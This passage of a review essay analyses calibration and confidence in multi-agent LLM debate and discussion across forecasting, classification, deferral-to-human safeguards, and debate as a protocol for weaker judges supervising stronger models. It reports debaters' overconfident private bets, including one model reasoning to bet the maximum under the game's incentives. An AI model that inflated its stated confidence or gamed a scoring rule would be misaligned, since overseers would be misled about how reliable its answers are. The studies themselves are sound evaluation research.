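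Shi argues that the models differ because larger ones talk in a more sophisticated way and so become overconfident. To measure this, Shi used CORE, a score that combines the variety of topics in a conversation, the repetition of words and the similarity of meaning between messages. According to the paper, discussion helps models that score below 0.35 and hurts those that score above it.

The paper's results don't fit that rule. Qwen-7B scored 0.404 and improved the most, while Llama-3.1-70B, the main example of harm, scored 0.341. All three Qwen models were above the cut-off, and their raw forecasts all improved. Across the six models, the correlation between CORE and the percentage gain from discussion is about +0.25, so models with more complex conversations gained slightly more. CORE's correlation with the change in λ is also weak, at about +0.23, though in the direction Shi expects. With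 only six models from two families, neither correlation is strong evidence. Model size doesn't explain the change in λ either, because λ also rose for the smallest model.

Shi also quotes two discussions in which Llama-3.1-70B was badly wrong. After talking, its agents put an 89 percent chance on Sam Altman starting a new company before 2025, and a 96 percent chance on Claudine Gay remaining president of Harvard through 2024. Neither happened, and the 3B model, also after discussion, gave both less than 5 percent. The paper doesn't give the 70B model's forecasts on those questions before discussion, so the examples don't show that discussion caused the mistakes.

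### What stronger forecasters would make it possible to test

The models in this study are old, and AI forecasting has changed a lot since. The organisation that runs ForecastBench reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems now probably match people with outstanding forecasting records. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

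Access to evidence accounts for a large part of the difference. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of several agents on 64 prediction-market questions. The system's Brier score was 0.100 with web search and 0.361 without it, so even a much better system can do worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent when it can't look anything up.

Improving forecasts may also require the opposite correction, a push away from 50 percent. Alur and colleagues found that their models stayed too close to 50 percent. On a set of ForecastBench questions, multiplying the log-odds by √3 to correct for this improved the Brier score of the average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), the same correction worsened a GPT-5.1 forecaster's Brier score by 1.7 percent.

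Yuan and colleagues also show how to separate the explanations that Shi's design confounds. Their forecaster started with a Brier score of 0.152, low enough that its forecasts carried real information. Shrinking its forecasts toward the mean for a group of related questions improved the score by 0.9 percent, and averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6 percent. A smaller model trained on past outcomes improved it by 9.3 percent when it saw the reasoning behind forecasts on related questions, but by only 2.7 percent when it saw the forecasts alone.

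In the version closest to a discussion, an agent read the reasoning from ten runs on the same question, but no agent replied to another. This version improved the score by 8.9 percent, and even the 9.3 percent gain wasn't significantly better than averaging. Reading the reasoning clearly helped more than seeing the numbers alone, but that difference would be very hard to detect with forecasts as weak as Shi's.

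An actual debate between stronger models gives a less favourable, though uncertain, result. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The copies had no web search but could see the market's past prices. Averaging their independent forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.159, compared with 0.170 when they criticised each other's forecasts first. Reliability was 0.020 in both cases, while resolution was 0.110 for the average and 0.100 for the debate. If the difference is real, debate reduced these models' discrimination without improving their calibration. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming a gap of this size would take roughly 2,000 questions or more.

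## Two-agent debate scored after the same recalibration

Shi's forecasts contained so little information that correcting them pushed every score toward 0.25, whatever the agents had discussed. Elahi and colleagues make the same kind of comparison on questions that models can partly answer. They apply temperature scaling, fitted on separate questions, to every system before comparing Brier scores. The June version, *Multiagent Protocols with Aggregated Confidence Signals* (Elahi and Di Eugenio, 2026), scored similar systems only on accuracy and on how well confidence ranked the answers. The September revision, written with Curry, added the recalibrated scores.

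### The pairs and the exchange

The study uses fourteen open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and forms six pairs for each of five benchmarks, 30 in all. Some pairs come from the same model family, but no pair uses the same model twice. The benchmarks are BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions; VAST and EZStance, where models classify a text as supporting, opposing or neutral toward a topic; HatEval, where they classify a text as hate speech or not; and the college-level part of MMLU. Each test set has between 1,789 and 2,971 questions, far more than Shi's 97 or so.

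Each model first answers alone and explains its answer. It then reads the other's answer and explanation once, and keeps its own answer, adopts the other's or gives a new one. The researchers use the score of the agent that did better on the validation questions as the debate's score, and they choose the single model for comparison in the same way.

The researchers measure confidence in two ways. The first is self-report, where a model rates its answer from 0 to 10 three times and the researchers average the ratings. The second is sequence probability, where they take the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and subtract the log-probability of the same answer when the input has no content. The subtraction corrects for the model's tendency to give certain answers regardless of the question.

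Each agent's confidence p also goes through beta calibration, which replaces it with

1 / (1 + e^(−(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c))),

where a, b and c come from the validation questions. The constant c lets this correction shift confidence as well as stretch it. *Sequential Probabilistic Uncertainty Estimation for Parallel Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems* also scores confidence after a fitted correction, but that 2026 paper compares ways of measuring confidence within a debate.

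### A ranking score that also depends on accuracy

Elahi and colleagues report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) alongside the Brier score. AUARC is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are dropped one at a time.

Suppose four answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Keeping the top one, two, three or all four gives accuracies of 100, 100, 67 and 75 percent, so AUARC, their average, is 85 percent. It would be 94 percent if the wrong answer had ranked last and 48 percent if it had ranked first.

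If confidence is unrelated to correctness, dropping the least confident answers doesn't change the expected accuracy, so AUARC equals accuracy. A debate that raised accuracy from 60 to 70 percent while confidence stayed unrelated to correctness would raise AUARC by ten points and lower the best achievable Brier score from 0.24 to 0.21. AUROC would stay at 0.5, because it doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) analyse these differences in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* and object that areas like AUARC put too much weight on wrong answers near the top of the confidence ranking.

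### Plain debate against the better single model

When confidence was measured by sequence probabilities, debate worsened the recalibrated Brier score on BoolQ from 0.154 to 0.174 and improved it on MMLU from 0.242 to 0.227. The table gives the results for self-reported confidence. F1 measures accuracy in a way that balances the labels, and both changes are in percentage points.

| Task | Brier, single model | Brier, debate | Brier, debate only after disagreement | Change in F1 from debate | Change in AUARC from debate |
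|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.149 | 0.169 | 0.139 | −4.8 | −1.5 |
| VAST | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.206 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| EZStance | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.226 | −8.2 | −5.1 |
| HatEval | 0.241 | 0.246 | 0.241 | −3.3 | −8.4 |
| MMLU | 0.237 | 0.214 | 0.231 | +4.4 | +8.4 |

So debate often changed the answers, not only the confidence. On BoolQ the single models had an average F1 of about 82 percent. If accuracy fell from 82 to 77 percent, the uncertainty term of the Brier score would rise from 0.148 to 0.177, which is more than the score's total increase. New mistakes could therefore explain the worse score without any loss of discrimination. AUARC also fell less than F1 on BoolQ, VAST and EZStance, which suggests that confidence ranked the answers as well as before or better. On HatEval the ranking probably got worse.

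The MMLU results favor debate most. An increase in accuracy from 56 to about 61 percent would lower the Brier score's uncertainty term by less than 0.01, but the Brier score fell by 0.015 with sequence probabilities and 0.023 with self-reports. AUARC also rose by more than F1. Debate therefore probably improved discrimination as well as accuracy, although MMLU had only 195 validation questions, so some of the improvement in the Brier score may reflect poorly fitted corrections. The study also did not test agents reconsidering alone, so a second attempt might have produced part of the gain on MMLU or of the losses on the other tasks.

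Limiting debate to questions on which the agents disagreed gave better Brier scores than full debate on every task except MMLU, with both kinds of confidence. With sequence probabilities, the scores for limited and full debate were 0.147 and 0.174 on BoolQ, 0.210 and 0.221 on VAST, 0.231 and 0.238 on EZStance, 0.242 and 0.243 on HatEval, and 0.237 and 0.227 on MMLU.

On BoolQ, limited debate improved the self-report score from 0.149 to 0.139, even though F1 hardly changed. This may be because agreement between agents is a sign that their answer is right. Limited debate uses an agent's confidence from before the exchange if the two agree and from after it if they don't, so the final number may reflect whether they agreed.

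### Confidence-gated fusion

Elahi and colleagues' own method combines both agents' confidence instead of reporting one agent's. It uses the debate selectively:

1. Each agent answers alone, reads the other's reasons and answers again, with a calibrated confidence each time.
2. An agent's revised answer replaces its first one only if the log-odds of its confidence rose by more than a threshold, which the researchers fit for each agent on the validation questions.
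3. If the two remaining answers agree, the method adds their log-odds. If they differ, it picks the more confident answer and subtracts the other agent's log-odds.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 for both agents on a yes-or-no question. Agent A says yes at 70 percent before the exchange and yes at 80 percent after it. Its log-odds rise from 0.85 to 1.39, so the revision stands. Agent B first says no at 60 percent and then switches to yes.

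If B is 75 percent confident in its new answer, its log-odds rise from 0.41 to 1.10 and the method keeps the switch. The agents now agree, with odds of 4 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the combined odds are 12 to 1, or 92 percent for yes. If B is only 65 percent confident after switching, its log-odds rise by 0.21, which is too little for the switch to stand. The method restores B's original no at 60 percent, so the agents disagree, whereas plain debate would have counted them as agreeing. Dividing A's odds of 4 by B's odds of 1.5 gives 2.67, or 73 percent for yes.

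With a positive threshold, the rule discards every revision that lowers confidence. If an agent reads a good objection and drops from 90 to 70 percent, the rule resets its confidence to 90. The method can still lower the combined confidence, but only because the agents' remaining answers differ or a later correction reduces it.

The formula also suits two-option questions better than MMLU's four-option ones. Suppose two agents with independent evidence each put 40 percent on the same option and 20 percent on each of the other three. If the options were equally likely at the start, the combined probability should be 57 percent. Adding log-odds gives 31 percent, because the formula treats any probability below 50 percent as evidence against an answer.

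The method nevertheless improved confidence on most tasks. After temperature scaling, its Brier score was better than the single model's in 29 of 30 pairs with sequence probabilities and in all 30 with self-reports, with a median gain of about 0.008. It was better than plain debate's in 27 pairs with sequence probabilities and 24 with self-reports. On BoolQ it scored 0.132 and 0.133 respectively, compared with 0.174 and 0.169 for debate. On MMLU it did worse than debate, at 0.232 and 0.223. A weighted vote over all four answers, two from before the exchange and two from after, did better there with sequence probabilities, at 0.220. Accuracy stayed close to the single model's. In contrast, taking the more confident agent's final answer, as ConfMAD does, lost about as much accuracy as plain debate on the first four tasks.

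But most of this improvement comes from combining two independent opinions and doesn't depend on the debate. One version combined the log-odds of the two answers the agents gave before reading each other's. With sequence probabilities, the full method beat this version by a median of only 0.08 AUARC points, and the median difference in Brier score was zero. Neither difference was statistically significant. With self-reports, the full method's gains were significant but tiny, at 0.45 AUARC points and 0.0005 in Brier score. The paper describes the version without debate as substantially less effective, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

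### The discount for repeated evidence

Because the agents' evidence overlaps, Elahi and colleagues multiply the combined log-odds by the discount described earlier. They fitted the discount separately for 30 pairs, two kinds of confidence and two versions of the method. It was nearly always below 1, with a median of 0.65. In the example of agents A and B, a discount of 0.65 would lower the 92 percent to 83 and the 73 percent to 65.

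The discount cut the average expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 with sequence probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with self-reports. AUARC changed by at most 0.15 points. The discount is temperature scaling with a temperature of 1 divided by the discount, so it has almost no effect on Brier scores computed after temperature scaling.

A discount of 0.65 fits the idea that agents who have talked repeat some of each other's evidence, but other kinds of overlap also lower the discount. In an example adapted from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), two experts forecast tomorrow's flip of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each has seen one flip land heads, so each puts 2/3 on heads. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should stay at 2/3, which corresponds to a discount of 0.5. If they saw different flips, it should be 3/4. Adding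 their log-odds gives 4/5, and bringing that down to 3/4 takes a discount of 0.79, even though the experts saw different flips and never spoke. This is because both flips are evidence about the same unknown bias, so the second adds less than the first. The median discount in the debates is about halfway between 0.5 and 0.79.

For similar reasons, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) recommends averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together and combining forecasts from separate sources more aggressively. However, models can make the same mistakes without working together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones.

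Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much dependence comes from talking. Three copies of a model either debated or reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness on a question, three agents are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, those that reconsidered alone for twelve rounds were worth between 1.70 and 2.10 voters, depending on the model. Those that debated were worth between 1.02 and 1.07. Shared tendencies therefore cost about one voter, and talking cost nearly another. Batra and colleagues tested three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters and measured correctness, not confidence. But a system that added these debaters' log-odds would count nearly the same opinion three times.

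The resulting overconfidence can be extreme when many answers are combined. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) pools answers from many models as if they were independent evidence. The pooled answers had an average confidence of 99.1 percent but an accuracy of 76.9 percent. Giving each answer an eighth of its original weight left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.7 percent.

### Deciding when to act on the group's answer

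A user who must decide whether to accept an answer or send it to a person can also fit a safeguard to past discussions, without changing how the agents talk. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, April 2026) introduced one called conformal social choice. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answer alone, then discuss for three more rounds. In every round, each model gives a probability for every option, and the method averages each option's probability across the models.

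The researchers then take questions with known answers and record the average probability the group assigned to the correct option. For a target of 95 percent, they choose a cut-off that the correct option reached on about 95 percent of those questions. With 99 questions, the cut-off would be the fifth-lowest recorded probability. On a new question, the method keeps every option at or above the cut-off, and the system acts alone only if exactly one option remains. If the cut-off is 4 percent and the group puts 90, 7 and 3 percent on three options, two remain, so the question goes to a person.

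If new questions resemble the old ones, the remaining set will contain the right answer at least 95 percent of the time on average, however badly calibrated the models are. In tests on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro and on two other benchmarks, it did so between 93.0 and 97.6 percent of the time. The guarantee applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as one option remains. It also sets no minimum on how often a single remaining option is right.

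The fitted cut-offs show that the group was more overconfident in its worst mistakes after discussion. In engineering, the cut-off fell from 2.5 percent before discussion to 0.5 percent after the last round, so the group then gave the right answer a probability below 0.5 percent on roughly one question in twenty. The cut-off fell on all ten tasks except mathematics.

Each round has its own cut-off, so the rounds can be compared after recalibration by the number of options that remain. A smaller set with the same coverage means the probabilities are more informative. Discussion shrank the average set from 2.09 options to 1.27 in physics and from 2.57 to 1.81 in chemistry. The sets shrank on eight tasks and grew on two, health and the logic benchmark LogiQA. The models may therefore have learned something in some subjects, even as they became more confident in their worst mistakes. The study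 didn't have them reconsider alone, so it can't show how much of this came from their peers.

Wang and colleagues also found that, of 1,963 MMLU-Pro questions on which the three models first disagreed, 23.9 percent ended with all of them agreeing on a wrong answer. Including questions on which they agreed from the start, 586 of 4,158 ended that way. The method flagged 81.9 percent of these by keeping more than one option, but it also flagged 31.9 percent of the unanimous right answers. These figures imply that about 4 percent of the unflagged unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 15 percent of all unanimous answers. The averaged probabilities therefore still contained information that was lost in the vote.

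A simple rule used that information about as well. Sending a question to a person whenever the group's top probability was below 95 percent flagged 79.4 percent of the unanimous wrong answers and 26.8 percent of the unanimous right ones. The conformal method adds the coverage guarantee and a list of plausible options for the person to check. In law, that list averaged almost seven of the ten options, and a system that stopped as soon as the list held a single option would have settled only 6.2 percent of the questions.

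In June, four of the same researchers and a new co-author proposed a way to limit how often a system acts on a wrong answer (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*). The method summarises each debate by the highest average probability and its lead over the second-highest. After each round, it finds the most similar past debates and computes the share in which the group's answer was right. It then subtracts one margin for differences between those debates and the new one, and another for chance. If the result is above a set level, the system acts. Otherwise it continues the debate or, after the last round, passes the question to a person.

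The margin for chance is √(log(T × K / δ) / (2k)), where k is the number of similar debates, T the number of rounds, K the number of values of k the method tries, and δ the accepted chance that the bounds fail. The largest k in the paper's settings is 512, which gives a margin of 0.076. Even if the group had been right in all 512 similar debates, the method couldn't certify a reliability above about 92 percent.

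The system acted on 71.1 percent of MMLU-Pro questions and was right on 93.9 percent of those. On BIG-Bench Hard it acted on 84.4 percent and was right on 96.4 percent of those. But on MuSR, a small and difficult reasoning benchmark, it acted on only 9 percent. The guarantee is much looser than these results. For MMLU-Pro it allowed wrong actions on up to 38 percent of all questions, although the system would have been wrong on only 16 percent if it had acted on every final answer. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how similar debates behave, which the researchers can test but not prove.

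When Wang and colleagues tuned a plain confidence threshold to act as often as their method on the four benchmarks where the method worked well, the threshold's accuracy was within half a point of the method's. They present the method as a way to set a limit before deployment, not as a better way to pick out reliable answers. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) instead uses the record of the deliberation, which shows how the agreement formed. Its system for medical questions, ProbeGuard, decides from that record when to abstain, with a certified limit on the error rate among the answers it gives.

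## Debates and discussions that raise confidence

The groups in *From Debate to Decision* became more confident in their worst mistakes as they talked, while Shi's forecasting agents mostly moved toward 50 percent. Three other studies compared models' stated confidence before and after an exchange, and it rose in all three. So discussion doesn't generally lower models' confidence. It's harder to say how much of the rise was unjustified, but simple arithmetic gives a minimum for one of the studies.

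### Two debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy proposals adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships. One would let voters recall US state governors, and another would cap any individual's voting rights in a large social media platform at 15 percent. The models, now old, included OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several from Qwen and DeepSeek.

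Each debate had three rounds, with both sides writing opening speeches at the same time, then rebuttals, then closing speeches. After each speech, the debater privately bet between 0 and 100 that it would win and explained why. It placed the opening bet before seeing the opponent's case. By the closing bet, it had read the opponent's first two speeches but not the third.

The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four versions. Different models debated each other in the first version. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told so. The researchers also told the models in one of these three that they had exactly a 50 percent chance of winning, and made the bets public in another.

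| Version | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Both closing bets above 50 | Both above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 100% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 95.0% | 35.0% |
| Copies, 50% chance stated | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 61.7% | 0% |
| Copies, public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 93.3% | 33.3% |

Over all 240 debates, both sides ended above 50 in 87.5 percent. (The paper's text gives 61.7 percent, which doesn't match its own breakdown.)

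Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100 percent, even if the proposal is much easier to attack than to defend. If each side bets 80 on itself, the bets can't both be accurate estimates from the same information. The debaters' information differs slightly, because each has just written a speech that the other hasn't read, so both could reasonably bet a little above 50 in a particular debate.

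We can calculate how overconfident the debaters were on average without knowing who won, because exactly half of the 120 debaters in 60 debates win. In debates between different models, the average closing bet of 83.3 was therefore 33.3 points too high, and the average opening bet was 22.9 points too high. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so it must have been at least 0.229 at the start and 0.333 at the end.

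Measuring discrimination, however, does require knowing the winners. The eventual winners may have gained more confidence than the losers, which would have made the bets more informative even as they became less calibrated. Prasad and Nguyen had six AI judges decide the debates between different models. The judges were unanimous in only 38.3 percent of these debates and favoured the side opposing the proposal in 71.7 percent. The researchers decided not to rely on these verdicts.

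Nine of the ten models raised their bets significantly when they faced other models. Gemma 3 27B rose the most, from 67.5 to 88.3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 65.4 to 64.0. People are overconfident about debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study by Meer and Van Wesep (2007) in which college debaters estimated their chances of winning at 65 percent on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

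The rise in confidence is least convincing in the version that stated the 50 percent chance. About half of it came from two models that started below 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 36 to 54 and Qwen-Max from 43 to 62, so part of their rise corrected underconfidence. The other eight models went from 52.6 to 56.9 on average, and o3-mini bet exactly 50 at the start and end of every debate.

### Whether the debaters were playing a role

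These debaters didn't choose their side, so a high bet may be part of playing the assigned role. The instructions encouraged this by requiring every rebuttal to explain why the debater's side would win and every closing speech to list the gaps in the opponent's answers. The debater then placed its bet right after arguing that it should win.

A model's bet that it will win a debate also differs from its belief in the proposal. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' views on subjective questions before they debated, and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. A debater can therefore be assigned a side it disagrees with, and may still expect to win.

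The private bets were meant to rule out bluffing, since a model can't intimidate an opponent with a bet the opponent never sees. Making the bets public made almost no difference, so bluffing probably isn't the cause. But a model can keep playing the role of a debater even when its bets are private.

Telling the debater in the prompt that its chance of winning is 50 percent is a better test. A model that was only playing a confident advocate would have ignored this information, but the average opening bet fell by 14 points. The bets seem to respond to the stated odds, although some models may simply have repeated the number.

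Two other versions of the debates between copies reduced the rise without mentioning 50 percent. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to consider why each side could win, the average bet rose by 3.1 points, from 67.0 to 70.1, compared with 11.1 points in the ordinary debates between copies. When they falsely told debaters that the opponent was highly skilled, it rose by 6.7 points. Writing arguments for only one side may therefore cause much of the increase, as it may in people who have to explain a choice to others. No debater wrote all three speeches without reading an opponent's, so we don't know whether the exchange itself contributed anything.

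The betting rules are a separate weakness, because they don't reward honest probabilities. As the paper describes them, a winner receives its own bet plus the opponent's, and a loser forfeits its bet. If p is the debater's chance of winning, b its bet and c the opponent's bet, its expected gain is

p(b + c) − (1 − p)b = b(2p − 1) + pc.

A debater with a 60 percent chance of winning should bet 100, and one with a 40 percent chance should bet nothing. If the winner only gets its own stake back, the best bet is always zero. In one debate, a model reasoned that it should bet the maximum because its copy would bet a lot.

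But such calculations probably don't explain most of the overconfidence. A separate model compared the bets with the private reasoning behind them. It rated 3.1 percent of bets as higher than the reasoning supported in debates between different models, and 11.6 percent in the ordinary debates between copies of the same model.

Models also give too much confidence to competing claims when nobody has assigned them a side. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own, added up the confidence that models gave to all four options of a multiple-choice question. The total should be 100 percent, but it ranged from roughly 198 to 315 percent when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135 to 243 percent when they appeared as the user's. Role-play therefore can't fully explain totals above 100 percent, though this result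 doesn't explain why bets rise from one round to the next.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) restricts debaters even more by forbidding them to concede. Under that rule, it makes more sense to measure the confidence of the judge than that of the debaters, since the judge has no side to defend and may well become less sure.

### Discussions that aim for a shared answer

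Role-play is less of a concern when agents can change their answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* studied groups of three, five or seven open models, ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks included medical exams, financial calculations, ethical judgments and programming. Of the 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer.

In most of the tasks other than programming, agents followed the standard discussion procedure and also shared their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose the answer.

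The paper gives the rise in confidence and the final level, and subtracting one from the other gives the starting level:

| | Runs that ended right | Runs that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first round | 87.6 | 78.9 |
| Confidence in the final round | 93.1 | 89.3 |
| Rise | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Rise after an agent changed its answer | 10.6 | 7.4 |

Relative to the room it had to rise, confidence grew by similar amounts whether groups ended up wrong or right. It covered 50 percent of the distance to 100 in the groups that ended up wrong and 45 percent in those that ended up right. The rise in points was almost twice as large in the wrong runs, mainly because they started lower, so it doesn't show that discussion mostly strengthened mistakes.

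A fixed formula that moved every confidence halfway to 100 would have produced final averages of 93.8 and 89.4, very close to the real ones. This shrinkage toward 100, rather than 50, would halve the gap between the two averages but leave AUROC unchanged. The actual gap fell from 8.7 points to 3.8. It is unclear from the averages whether confidence moved this uniformly, and the paper reports no AUROC for confidence, so discrimination may have improved or worsened.

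Groups that agreed at once may also distort the comparison. They had only one round, so their confidence could not rise, and they made up about 39 percent of the runs that ended right but only 11 percent of those that ended wrong. The paper doesn't say whether its averages count them as a rise of zero. If they do, confidence in the groups that held a discussion rose by about 9.1 points when they ended right and 11.7 when they ended wrong, which is a much smaller difference.

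Some increase in confidence was also justified, because the answers improved. Across the six tasks that didn't involve programming, the first-round majority was right in 38.7 percent of runs and the final answer in 55.8 percent, though part of this gain may come from agents that gave no answer at first. If the confidence figures apply to the same runs, average confidence rose by about 8 points while accuracy rose by 17. The models would then have become slightly less overconfident, but they would still have had about 91 percent confidence in answers that were right 56 percent of the time. Overall calibration can therefore improve even when confidence in wrong answers rises without justification.

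Agents also became more confident after changing their answers, though the confidence levels before and after the change refer to different answers. The increase was about 3 points larger in runs that ended with the correct answer, which is weak evidence that confidence responded to something useful. But agents probably switch mostly when they're unsure, and unusually low confidence tends to rise when they're asked again. The study didn't include agents that reconsidered alone, so it can't separate this tendency from the effect of discussion.

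### When two agents agree

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) tested discussion between Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size on CLadder, a benchmark of 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The correct answers come from formal causal models, and some contradict common sense.

One agent, chosen at random, answers first. The other looks for errors in its solution and gives its own answer. If they agree, the discussion ends. If they disagree, the first agent can change its answer or defend it. If it defends its answer, the second agent takes the final turn.

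Discussion raised accuracy from 84.2 to 89.4 percent for Qwen3 and from 78.0 to 87.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The agents' initial confidence was generally as high on wrong answers as on right ones. Confidence then rose sharply for answers both agents accepted. When the second agent agreed immediately, it was very confident even if the first had been unsure. An agent that changed its answer usually became more confident too.

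Agents that defended their answers, however, didn't lose confidence after reading a criticism from an agent that disagreed. Their confidence tended to go up whatever happened, although disagreement should make calibrated agents less sure.

Agreement justifies some of the increase. If the agents made mistakes independently, their initial accuracies would imply that a shared answer is right about 95 percent of the time. That estimate is too high, because the second agent reads the first one's solution before answering. The agents are also related, since this version of DeepSeek-R1 is built on an earlier Qwen model. Over all the questions, including those on which the agents first disagreed, the final answers were right roughly 88 percent of the time.

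Discussion corrected 577 wrong answers that the first agent had given with more than 90 percent confidence. Agents were more likely to change their answer when their opponent was more confident, although Vamosi and Forkert couldn't tell whether the agents were responding to the confidence number or to a better argument.

The prompts may also have raised confidence. Both the first prompt and the discussion prompt told the agents, "Be confident in your thinking". Vamosi and Forkert added this because the models had doubted their answers and taken too long in early tests, and they didn't run the experiment without it. No agent ever reported less than 60 percent confidence. The instruction could explain why criticism didn't lower confidence, but it doesn't easily explain why confidence rose later, since it was there from the start.

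## Panels of judges that lose confidence after a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues tested a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Under this proposal, two copies of a strong model argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. People became more confident after reading a debate, while model judges in panels became less confident. The model judges regained only part of their lost confidence when they discussed the debate with each other.

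### Ten topics and two kinds of judge

The questions cover ten topics in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Each topic has a true general belief and a false one. For example, one true belief is that scientists have built exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations per second, and the matching false belief is that they haven't yet. The ten topics are divided into 100 subtopics, each with a true and a false statement. A judge might have to decide whether the Frontier computer of 2022 was the first public exascale machine or only the first public petascale one, a thousand times slower. Someone who holds the false general belief will tend to choose the false statement.

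The procedure has up to four steps:

1. The judge chooses a statement and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. It reads a three-round debate in which each debater defends one statement.
3. It chooses again, with a new confidence.
4. In some panels, the judges then deliberate for three rounds. They share their main points, respond to each other and give a final answer.

The researchers kept responses from 507 of about 690 human participants. They asked people for their general beliefs and balanced the two groups. This wouldn't have worked for the models, which mostly answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, was right 85 percent of the time before reading anything. So the researchers wrote a correct or mistaken belief into each model's standing instructions and told it to answer from that perspective. The models' first answers matched the assigned belief 87 percent of the time.

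The homogeneous panels had three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the diverse panels, each judge had a demographic profile and used a model picked at random from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Judges with correct beliefs had a majority of one in half of the panels, and judges with mistaken beliefs had a majority of one in the other half. This design is why the homogeneous panels were about 50 percent accurate.

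### Confidence in the model panels

The table shows the panels that deliberated without having to agree. All figures are percentages.

| Panel | Confidence at start | After debate | After deliberation | Accuracy at start | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 84.5 | 80.0 | 81.6 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Seven copies | 84.6 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
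| Three, diverse | 85.0 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Seven, diverse | 85.4 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

The debate lowered average confidence by 3.3 to 4.7 points in all seven panel setups, including some that only voted or had to reach a consensus. Deliberation then raised confidence by 0.5 to 1.6 points, but it still ended 2.6 to 4.1 points below where it started. The recovery was statistically significant in every setup except the diverse panels of seven.

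These changes are small compared with the judges' overconfidence. In the panels of seven copies, average confidence was 34 points above accuracy at the start and 29 points above it after the debate. Deliberation then widened the gap to 33 points, because confidence rose while accuracy fell. In the diverse panels of seven, the gap was 24 points at the start, 23 after the debate and 17 after deliberation. Deliberation narrowed the gap because confidence rose only slightly and accuracy rose more.

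### Why confidence was upside down for some judges

After the debate, the judges were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief than in answers that contradicted it. Carro and colleagues used a regression to separate this effect from that of being right. Matching the belief added 10.0 points of confidence, and being right added only 3.5. If a wrong answer that contradicts the judge's belief has a confidence of 70, those figures imply the following:

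| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with a correct belief | 83.5 | 70 |
| Judge with a mistaken belief | 73.5 | 80 |

Confidence appeared to predict correctness very well for judges with a correct belief, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.89. Judges with a mistaken belief tended to be more confident in their wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.10 and 0.37, because their right answers contradicted their instructions. Both groups were more confident when they agreed with their instructions, and the first group's instructions were true, so its higher AUROC doesn't necessarily mean it was better at assessing its own answers.

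Someone who uses such a panel doesn't know which judges are mistaken, so the relevant AUROC covers all judges together. After deliberation, it was 0.44 and 0.48 in the two sizes of homogeneous panel, slightly worse than chance. In the diverse panels it stayed above chance, at 0.59 and 0.61.

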